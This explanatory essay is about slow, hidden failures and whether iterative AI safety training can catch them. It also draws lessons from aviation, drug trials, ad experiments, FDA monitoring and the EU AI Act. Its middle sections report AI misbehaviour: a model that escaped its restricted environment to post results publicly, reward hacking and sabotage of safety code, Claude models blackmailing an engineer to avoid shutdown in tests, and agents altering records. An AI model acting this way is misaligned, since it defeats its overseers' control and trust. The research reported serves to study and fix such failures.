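In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers a bonus for changes that reduce the error messages on a dashboard. Developers can earn the bonus by fixing a bug or by deleting the message that reports it. The program soon starts to fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have as much trouble as before. Over time they probably have more, because the company no longer hears about new problems. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the bonus is the same either way.

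Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way. It fixes some problems but also favours behaviour whose flaws people systematically overlook. He calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it is the only one he knows of that makes problems harder to see. He thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that a company notices early problems in a very capable AI and trains it until the company no longer sees them, without addressing their cause.

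Some problems stay hidden even when nobody rewards hiding them. Leaded petrol made people less intelligent and more aggressive, which is much harder to notice than a rise in deaths. Wentworth also imagines someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. It works perfectly, but the user never thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing how well it produces electricity would not show this.

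The executive's scheme goes wrong because deleting a message is easier than fixing a bug. The ticket-booking experiment, in which a filtered chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling, suggests that training can produce such shortcuts. But the rerun of the reading experiment with full passages suggests that hiding a fault is not always easier than fixing it.

### Replies and rejoinders

Readers of the essay objected that iteration can partly work. A training method that fixes nine problems and hides a tenth could still make a system safer, depending on how serious the tenth is. Wentworth replied that companies will train away visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them, so safety researchers add little by improving the method. His reply concerns where researchers should spend their time, and it could be right even if RLHF did more good than harm.

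Another objection was that researchers can often recast a hard problem in a form they can test, as they did in the shopping experiments by simulating outcomes. Wentworth largely agrees. He values research into models' internal calculations because it could make hidden problems visible enough to work on.

Critics also pointed out that trial and error has worked in most fields, which the essay accepts. They added that competition punishes organisations that hide too many problems. This is true only if enough customers can recognise a bad product, and the simulated customers who bought the wrong television gave the chatbot almost perfect ratings.

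The AI safety researcher Max Harms resumed the exchange in October 2025 with a reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* He imagines an extremely cautious project that starts with an AI of roughly human ability. The AI already accepts correction in situations like those in its training, and the project tries to make it do so in all situations. Harms expects such a project to fail but disputes Wentworth's certainty that it must.

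His rough estimates give the project a 75 per cent chance of surviving a sudden jump in the AI's ability, a 50 per cent chance of surviving deception and a 30 per cent chance of surviving confusion about the goal. Multiplying these gives about 11 per cent, assuming the three dangers are independent. If they had a common cause, a project that avoided one would be more likely to avoid the others, and its chance of success could be as high as 30 per cent.

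Harms compares testing an AI to teaching algebra. A teacher cannot see whether a student understands, but can set harder problems, watch for cheating and leave the room, and each correct answer is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth replied that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related, so the measurement can mislead them. For example, training can reward an AI for writing as though it had searched its reasoning for flaws, but cannot directly reward it for having searched. The two disagree mainly about how much good behaviour in tests reveals about its cause.

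### Developers' case for gradual deployment

AI companies make a more practical argument for iteration. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at all kinds of thinking, to arrive in a sudden leap. To prepare for that, developers would have had to treat weaker systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it releases each one and uses what it learns to make the next one safe. It says it may still limit riskier models to trusted users or controlled settings.

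According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised this position, arguing that it tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A harm that takes two years to appear cannot provide such evidence, so such a rule would protect least against slow failures.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example of gradual deployment. The company let some of its staff use a new model that could work alone for very long periods, and monitored what it did. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. In one case, it was instructed to share its results only within the company, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they encountered such restrictions.

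OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. At least one repair seems to have addressed an underlying cause. OpenAI had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This training should also prevent some failures not yet seen, if they come from forgotten instructions.

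However, these failures surfaced during a short period of limited use, and a few weeks without an observed failure are weak evidence about failures that take a year to surface. Developers also cannot always undo the harm, even when they discover a failure quickly. OpenAI soon took down the public post, but several people had already seen it and used the model's method in their own work.

### A model of shared causes

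Gradual deployment protects against hidden failures only if they share a cause with visible ones and the repair addresses that cause. We can add this condition to the earlier model, in which a product has 100 quick faults and 10 slow ones that take people an average of 156 weeks to find.

Suppose a fraction *s* of the slow faults each share a root with a quick fault, and every repair removes the root. By the time people have found all the quick faults, these slow faults have gone too. The expected number of slow faults left after *t* weeks is then

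10(1 − *s*)e^(−*t*/156).

After 26 weeks, 7.6 slow faults remain if *s* is 0.1 and 1.7 if *s* is 0.8, compared with 8.5 in the original model. In all three cases, slow faults make up nearly all the remaining faults, so a team would need to know their number, rather than their share, to tell whether its repairs are reaching shared roots.

Some repairs may only hide a failure, as Wentworth fears. Let *h* be the fraction of repairs that leave the root in place and turn a quick fault into a slow one. Ignoring any slow faults that people find in the meantime, the number of slow faults becomes

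10(1 − *s*(1 − *h*)) + 100*h*.

| Repairs that only hide the failure | Slow faults left if *s* = 0.1 | Slow faults left if *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 19.1 | 12.8 |

If *s* is 0.8, the product ends up with more than its original ten slow faults once about 7 per cent of repairs hide failures. If *s* is 0.1, 1 per cent is enough. These thresholds are low because the product has ten quick faults for every slow one, so even a small share of bad repairs creates many slow faults. If the product had ten faults of each kind, the thresholds would be about 44 and 9 per cent.

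A team cannot calculate *s* from its repair log, because the log doesn't include faults that nobody has found. It can roughly estimate *s* by setting some tests aside, not looking at them while making repairs, and then checking whether their results have improved too. Researchers have done this with language models.

### Chat training and agent tasks

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which act through tools such as email programs and databases. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a model that had learned "reward hacking", or earning a high score in training without doing the task properly. The model cheated on programming exercises, for example by making the tests report success when its program did not work. It then began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code meant for safety research.

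The researchers tried to repair this with ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the misbehaviour disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some agent tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the repair had worked.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that worked: preventing the model from cheating, making its safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in the exercise. Inoculation prompting didn't fix the visible fault, since the model still learned to cheat, but it reduced the wider, hidden misbehaviour that grew from the cheating by 75 to 90 per cent. This is probably because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to behave like a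 system that breaks rules.

#### Teaching the answer or the reason

Anthropic later compared narrow and broad repairs directly. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this was largely due to a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of chat conversations without tools.

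Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this text it fell to about 1 per cent.

The researchers then tried training that looked quite different from the tests. In each example, a user described their own ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This training worked as well as the largest set of imitation tests with one twenty-eighth as much text, and it produced better behaviour in a broader automated assessment. The result depended on the quality of the reasoning. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles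 more closely, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the broader training. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which had tried the method, warn that training on imitations of a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. This is close to Wentworth's criticism.

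Even the broader repair covered only part of the problem. When Anthropic explored a wider range of simulated workplaces, it found agents altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript.

#### How far a repair spreads

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They traced much of this to a few patterns in the model's internal activity, including one they called a "toxic persona". Weakening these patterns reduced many kinds of misbehaviour at once.

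Repairing the model took surprisingly few examples. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The same number of examples of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, brought the rate down to 0.5 per cent. The health advice addressed the cause of the widespread misbehaviour, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did.

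To see what such repairs leave behind, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers like computer code, it gave misaligned answers ten times as often, though still only 0.41 per cent of the time.

Mixing good examples with bad ones reduced misbehaviour overall but left a larger problem, because the remaining misbehaviour was concentrated where ordinary tests would miss it. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about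 the fish recipes would have had no reason to try that question.

A repair may have less effect in situations that are less like the one it was made for. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that bad training had less effect on prompts that the original model represented as more distant from the training examples. If repairs follow the same pattern, *s* would vary among the hidden faults in a single model. It would be high for those that closely resemble the visible faults and low for the rest.

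A model that refuses a harmful request in chat can still act on it when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Depending on the model, between 10 and 52 per cent of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe action when it had tools. Command R had the lowest rate, partly because it seldom used tools. Whenever it did act on a harmful request, the action was unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so some of the difference between chat and tool use may come from the wording.

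The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside the models. In all five, a signal linked to refusing in chat was weaker before unsafe actions than it was in chat. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13 and 90 per cent of these actions, depending on the model, so refusing in chat and acting safely seem to share part of a cause. But strengthening the signal is a crude fix, because it worked mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all.

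One reason safety spreads less easily than ability may be that the safe way to do a task can change more sharply from one task to the next than the simplest way does. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* Suppose a drone has to reach one of two neighbouring houses. The direct routes are almost identical, but the safe routes may pass on opposite sides of a power line. The researchers proved a version of this for a simple class of control problems. They also trained a simulated drone and a customer-service agent to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents learned the training tasks about equally well from both, but had much more trouble imitating the safe teacher on new tasks.

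Other results are more encouraging. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), researchers used 55 tasks involving only computer files to teach agents to resist attacks, then tested them on eight other kinds of tool, such as databases and shopping sites. Attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 41 to 63 per cent of the time. An existing defence set up on the same file tasks cut this to between 16 and 34 per cent, and the researchers' own method did better in nearly every case. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents kept 84 per cent of their safety gains after further training to be helpful.

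Fixes seem more likely to work beyond the tests used to develop them when those tests are varied. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to fix ten known problems in small models, including flattery and deception. The agents tuned each method on three to five different tests of the same problem. For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Methods tuned on a single test did not carry over reliably.

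A model may improve on a single test through a trick that works only there, and such a trick is harder to find when there are several different tests. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents cannot work on a failure that has no test. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work, because each attempted fix would take so long to check.

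### What commercial aviation does differently

Commercial aviation is probably the best example of an industry that has learned from its failures. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a drop in risk by a factor of about 39. Better engines, navigation and training all contributed, and many of these improvements came from investigating accidents.

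An early case shows why finding the cause matters. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, broke up near the Italian island of Elba. Nobody knew why, so engineers modified the parts they suspected. The Comets returned to service in March, and another broke up about two weeks later.

British investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the changes in air pressure during flight. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights because of metal fatigue, in which repeated stress makes small cracks grow. Fatigue develops slowly, so a new aircraft can pass a pressure test and still fail years later. Other pressurised airliners could develop similar cracks, so manufacturers began to design and test against fatigue even in aircraft that had never had such an accident, which corresponds to a high value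 of *s*.

Investigators can look for causes more freely when they don't have to defend earlier decisions. Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but doesn't build aircraft or regulate airlines, so it can criticise manufacturers and regulators.

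Airlines also learn from accidents that almost happened. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to other airlines.

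In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect such reports in confidence. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. This gives people a reason to reveal problems before anyone is hurt, unlike the scheme of Wentworth's executive, who paid people to make problems disappear from view.

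The fixes after the Virginia crash went beyond that one approach. The authorities clarified the instructions that controllers give pilots and required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when the aircraft is too close to the ground. The device works whatever the reason for the mistake, so it also protects against errors that no crew has made yet.

The aviation industry does not always fix the cause of a crash before it leads to another. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Regulators told pilots how to respond, and Boeing began work on new software, but airlines kept flying the model. In March 2019, the same software caused a second crash, in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people. Boeing later changed the software to compare readings from two sensors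 instead of relying on one.

Aviation also has an advantage over many industries in that nobody can overlook an airliner crash. We can learn much less from its accident record about harms that build up slowly. Many small piston-engined aircraft in the United States still burn leaded petrol, decades after cars stopped using it. The lead doesn't make them crash, so accident investigators have no crash to trace to it.

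## Ways to find slow failures sooner

Scientists can detect the lead from small aircraft without waiting for a crash, by measuring it in the air around an airport or in the blood of children who live nearby. Other slow failures are also easier to find when someone looks for them, but the best method depends on what is causing the delay. If nothing has triggered the fault yet, engineers can try to trigger it early. If the fault is already doing unnoticed harm, they can check a sample of users. If people have noticed the harm but don't know the cause, engineers need to compare users with similar people who didn't use the product.

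### Triggering a fault early

The solid-state drives that failed at 40,000 hours showed no symptoms before then. An engineer who could set a test drive's internal counter to 39,999 hours might have seen the failure an hour later. Similarly, a payroll company can set the date on a test computer to 29 February and process a resignation. These tests take little effort, but someone has to think of trying that number or date. AI-assisted code audits can sometimes find such a fault without triggering it.

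Engineers speed up physical wear with heat, vibration or repeated loads. Many of the chemical processes that age electronic parts follow the Arrhenius equation. According to this equation, raising the temperature from *T*₁ to *T*₂ speeds up the process by a factor of

e^((*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)).

The temperatures are in kelvin, *E* is the energy needed to start the process and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a part ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C, so a six-week test at 125°C can simulate nearly nine years of use at 55°C. If *E* is really 0.5 electronvolts, the same test simulates only about two and a half years. Heat barely speeds up some kinds of damage, and too much heat can break a part in a way that would never happen in normal use.

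Researchers can't speed up a human life to find harms sooner. Higher doses sometimes bring out a harm sooner in animals, but mice survived huge doses of thalidomide, which was falsely reassuring. Chatbot developers can simulate long conversations and show raters the outcomes, but raters will see only the outcomes that the simulation includes.

### Early indicators and the CAST trials

When researchers can't speed up a late effect, they often measure something that tends to come before it, such as high blood pressure before a stroke. This indicator can mislead them if a treatment improves it without improving the outcome.

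In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs could suppress these beats, but *Preliminary report* (1989) notes that nobody knew whether this reduced the risk of death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three of the drugs. Its researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only if a drug could suppress their extra beats, so the treatment worked in every participant by that early indicator.

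The researchers stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3 per cent), as had 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 per cent), according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. Non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so milder side effects would have given no warning.

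The indicator measured only the drugs' effect on extra heartbeats, while the number of deaths reflected all their effects. The drugs led to about 48 additional deaths per 1,000 patients. If suppressing the extra beats had prevented 10 deaths per 1,000, the drugs must have caused about 58 in other ways. The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused deaths.

The researchers kept testing the third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on it. These deaths came quickly, but as with rofecoxib, a doctor treating only a few patients could hardly have recognised them as a side effect.

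If a company had chosen among heart drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats, it could have favoured drugs that killed people. Choosing by an early indicator can therefore actively select for slow failures, just as choosing by an immediate rating can.

### Checking users who haven't complained

The photograph company could have found its compression defect in the first week, instead of after three years, by opening originals at random. The defect ruined one file in 1,000, so a check of 3,000 files would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one ruined photograph.

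Random checks also help when people report one kind of mistake more often than another. In the earlier example, a team received five reports a month of each kind, although there were 10 wrong refusals and 250 wrong permissions. If the team makes 10,000 decisions a month and reviews 400 of them at random, it will find about ten wrong permissions and usually no wrong refusals, which shows that the limit is too loose. A lender can't find its wrong refusals by reviewing files, but it could lend to 20 of its 200 rejected applicants, chosen at random, and accept some losses to learn how many would repay.

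A company can look for harms that develop later by contacting users at fixed times and asking how things turned out. The answers can mislead if the people who were harmed are less likely to reply. Suppose 1,000 people follow a chatbot's advice and 300 of them regret it a year later. If 20 per cent of those 300 reply to a survey, compared with 40 per cent of the others, only 18 per cent of the people who reply will report regret, although the true figure is 30 per cent. The survey also can't show how many people would have regretted their decision without the chatbot.

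### Long-running comparison groups

Companies can measure what would have happened without a change by keeping a group of users who don't receive it. Google did this to find out whether people learn to ignore ads. An ordinary A/B test lasts a few days or weeks and may show that more ads bring in more clicks, but it ends before users have had time to tire of the ads.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running the test for longer isn't enough. The direct effect of the extra adverts can vary with the season and with other updates, and even small variations can hide a change in users' habits. Suppose people who see the old page click on 10 adverts per 100 searches all year. In September, people who see the new page, which has more adverts, click on 12. In December they still click on 12, but Christmas shoppers welcome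 the extra adverts, and people who see the new page for the first time that day click on 13. The regular users have therefore become about 8 per cent less likely to click, even though their click rate is the same as in September.

To make this comparison, Google's researchers show the new page each day to a fresh group of people who normally see the old one. The new page's regular users also see it that day, so any difference between the two groups comes from what they saw before. At the end of the study, the researchers also show the same page to the regular users and to people who never had the extra adverts. If the regular users still click less, the months of extra adverts must have changed their habits.

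A typical study lasted about three months. The effect was strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile pages by about 50 per cent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the reduction benefited both users and the business.

The researchers then used the results to build an early indicator, a model that predicts from the quality of the adverts how users' habits will change. They checked it against real long-term effects, which doctors had not been able to do when they used extra heartbeats as an indicator before CAST. The model worked for many changes to the advertising system, but the effects of changes to the page design were much harder to predict. The researchers also had few results to learn from, since each took a three-month study.

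A company can keep a comparison group for much longer. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis describes how Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps some users out of all of them to measure the combined effect of the changes. Such a group helps detect harm that builds up in small steps. Suppose each of five updates to a chatbot raises the share of answers that endorse a bad plan by one percentage point, from 2 to 7 per cent in all. Detecting the effect of one update takes about 3,800 answers from each version, but detecting the total rise by comparing the newest version with the original takes only about 270 from each.

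Such a comparison shows that something has gone wrong, but not which change caused it. It can also miss harm to outsiders. If a chatbot helps criminals write fraudulent emails, the victims may be in either group or in neither. The comparison group also has to go without improvements, which is hard to justify if one of them fixes a dangerous fault.

### Searching health records with Sentinel

Researchers can use health records to make comparisons that nobody planned when the patients were treated. A 2007 US law required the FDA to build a system to actively look for harm from medicines. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) explains how the resulting system, Sentinel, works. Insurers and other organisations convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. The centre sends them all the same program, and each runs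 it and returns a summary of the results. In April 2024 the records covered 128.7 million people whose data were still being updated.

Sentinel can help the FDA act on very little initial evidence. FDA staff read a report of one infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. They used Sentinel to find out how children were using beta-blockers and how often low blood sugar followed. These results and other evidence led the agency to approve a new warning for all beta-blockers.

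A search can also fail to support a suspicion. In 2019, a small registry of pregnant women suggested that modafinil and armodafinil, two drugs that keep people awake, might cause heart defects in babies. Two analyses with Sentinel found no link. The FDA counts 784 completed analyses since 2016, which have contributed to 12 labelling changes, four safety communications and one withdrawal.

In the beta-blocker and modafinil cases, someone already suspected a particular harm. The FDA has also begun to search without a specific suspicion, using software called TreeScan that checks many possible diagnoses at once. In 2022 it tested this on three medicines with at least 25,000 new users each, and most of the alerts were for known effects or illnesses the patients were likely to have anyway. Sentinel Operations Center reports that two alerts from the whole programme led to a formal follow-up, and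 the FDA closed both at an early stage. The method has yet to reveal a confirmed new harm. The 2022 tests also left out cancer and pregnancy outcomes, so they could not have found a harm like that of DES.

Sentinel's records also cover many people but generally don't follow them for long. They hold about 1.3 billion person-years of data under 371 million patient identifiers, an average of three and a half years each. Some people probably have several identifiers because they changed insurer. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA found 25 safety questions that it could not study, partly because the records did not follow people for long enough. Many of these questions concerned cancer. Missing clinical detail, such as laboratory results, was a more common obstacle and affected 60 questions. The FDA is nevertheless using Sentinel to check whether three psoriasis drugs cause lymphoma, a type of cancer.

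### Estimating how many faults remain

A team can't list the faults it has missed, but it can estimate how many there are. One method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's use in software inspections to 1992.

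Suppose two reviewers independently examine the same program. One finds 30 faults, the other finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found 12 of the first reviewer's 30 faults, or 40 per cent. If that reviewer also found 40 per cent of all the faults, the 20 faults must be 40 per cent of the total, which makes 50. In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* faults with *m* in common, the estimate is

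*ab*/*m* = 30 × 20/12 = 50.

Together they have found 38 different faults (30 + 20 − 12), so an estimated 12 remain.

This estimate is too low if some faults are hard for both reviewers to find. Suppose the program also contains 30 faults that neither reviewer could recognise, because they cause trouble only after a year of use. The reviewers' lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 50. But the true total is 80, and 42 faults remain undiscovered instead of 12.

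The error doesn't depend on a fault being impossible to find. Let *p* and *q* be the two reviewers' chances of finding a particular fault. With many faults, the estimate is roughly the true number multiplied by

(average *p* × average *q*)/(average of *pq*).

If both reviewers tend to find the same faults and miss the same others, the average of *pq* is larger than the product of the averages, so the estimate is too low. If the reviewers specialise in different faults, they will find few of the same ones and the estimate will be too high.

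Tests on real inspections have given mixed results. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used real mistakes in documents from a university course, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

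A team can also plant faults and see how many the testers find. Suppose it plants 20 and the testers find 15 of them, along with 60 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found 75 per cent of both, so there were 80 real faults and 20 remain. But people tend to plant faults that are easy to imagine. If the testers found only 30 per cent of the real faults, there were 200 and 140 remain.

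Planting faults is also a way to measure how long detection takes. The photograph company could damage a few files in test accounts and see how long its staff took to notice. Sentinel's researchers did something similar after the COVID-19 pandemic changed how often people saw a doctor. They used pandemic records to repeat an analysis of a known link between a medical product and a health outcome, so that an unexpected result would reveal a problem with the data. The pandemic affected healthcare use most between March and July 2020, and the researchers advised caution with records from that period.

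### Deciding what to repair first

A team that finds warning signs of a slow fault still has to decide whether to investigate it before the problems customers are complaining about. It can estimate how much harm an early investigation would prevent by multiplying the chance that the fault is real, the harm it would do each month, and the number of months before it would surface anyway.

Suppose an engineer at the photograph company has time to investigate one problem this month:

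| Suspected fault | Complaints a month | Chance it is real | Harm a month | Months until it surfaces anyway | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed logins | 400 | 90% | 50 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| Missing search results | 20 | 50% | 30 | 4 | 60 |
| Damaged originals | 0 | 10% | 100 | 36 | 360 |

Ranking by expected harm reverses the order that complaints would give. The figures are guesses, but even if the chance that originals are being damaged were only 1 per cent, investigating it would prevent more expected harm (36) than investigating the logins. The method still needs some warning sign, such as two damaged files that an employee happened to see. GM's engineers had such a sign when cars stalled, but they didn't class the stalling as a safety problem.

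Whenever teams loosen a limit, they should also check what else the change allows. The Multiview tool does this for access rules before anyone applies a change. With medicines, regulators may have to check afterwards. Alosetron, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, can cause ischaemic colitis, in which the bowel gets too little blood. In 2016 the FDA relaxed the rules for prescribing it, for example by making training for doctors optional. The agency later used Sentinel to measure how often women who started the drug between 2016 and 2020 developed the condition. The rate was consistent with the one already on the label, and the FDA ended the special prescribing programme. If the FDA had waited for complaints, it would have heard from doctors who found the rules a burden, but might not have learned whether relaxing them had harmed patients.

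### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

Outsiders can act on a harm only if they hear about it, so the European Union's AI Act requires companies to monitor and report some failures. These duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers, or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can identify any need for corrective or preventive action. They must follow a written plan, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. The European Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including an optional template, by 2 September 2027.

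Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, providers must report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health and violations of fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A similar rule might have spared GM's investigators years of confusion over the redesigned ignition switch.

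These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 keep their original starting date. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules defining that category were also postponed, so the duties probably won't have any effect until the later dates. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A slow fault in an old, unchanged system could therefore remain outside the rules.

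The reporting duty does not cover harm that nobody has connected to an AI system. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects qualified applicants over 50. The applicants see only a refusal, and the employer sees a list of good candidates. Nobody is aware of an incident, so the 15-day period never starts. Article 73 can therefore speed up detection only after someone suspects a problem, although the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists early detection of risks as one of the article's aims.

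The required monitoring could detect such harm if the provider's plan includes comparing results for applicants of different ages. A provider that collected only error messages and complaints would miss it. Detection therefore depends largely on how strictly regulators judge the plans.

Most chatbots run on general-purpose models, which are not high-risk merely because many people use them. The most powerful of these models have separate reporting rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two to 15 days, including 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. Under these rules too, someone has to suspect that the model is connected to the harm before reporting it.

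### The costs of looking earlier

Searching for harms that nobody has reported produces false alarms. Suppose a regulator checks 2,000 combinations of a drug and an illness, and the drug causes the illness in ten of them. If the search detects 80 per cent of the real harms and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other cases, it will produce 8 correct alarms and about 20 false ones. The regulator could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more of the small increases in common illnesses that are already the hardest to notice. Investigating false alarms also takes time, and people may stop taking the alarms seriously, as Coverity's customers did.

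Waiting for long-term results delays the benefits of a good product as well as the harm of a bad one. If a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, then during an extra six-month trial about 500 people would die whom the drug would have saved. A company can compromise by releasing a product to a few people first. In the earlier example of a harm that takes 36 months to appear, a release to 1,000 people instead of 100,000 prevented nearly all further cases but delayed discovery by about ten months. Few software companies would keep a product from 99 per cent of their customers for nearly four years.

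Following people for years also threatens their privacy. A chatbot company that wanted to learn whether its advice damaged marriages would have to keep records of who had asked about their marriage and contact them later. Sentinel reduces the risk by leaving patients' records with the organisations that already hold them. It could follow patients for longer by linking records from different sources, but those organisations would first have to agree on a method that protects patients' identities.

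All these methods also require someone to guess what to look for. TreeScan reduces the guessing by checking many diagnoses at once, but it can't find a harm that doctors don't record as a diagnosis. A chatbot company could follow its users for ten years, measuring their loneliness, sleep and income, and still miss that they had become worse at writing letters, because it never asked them to write one without the chatbot.
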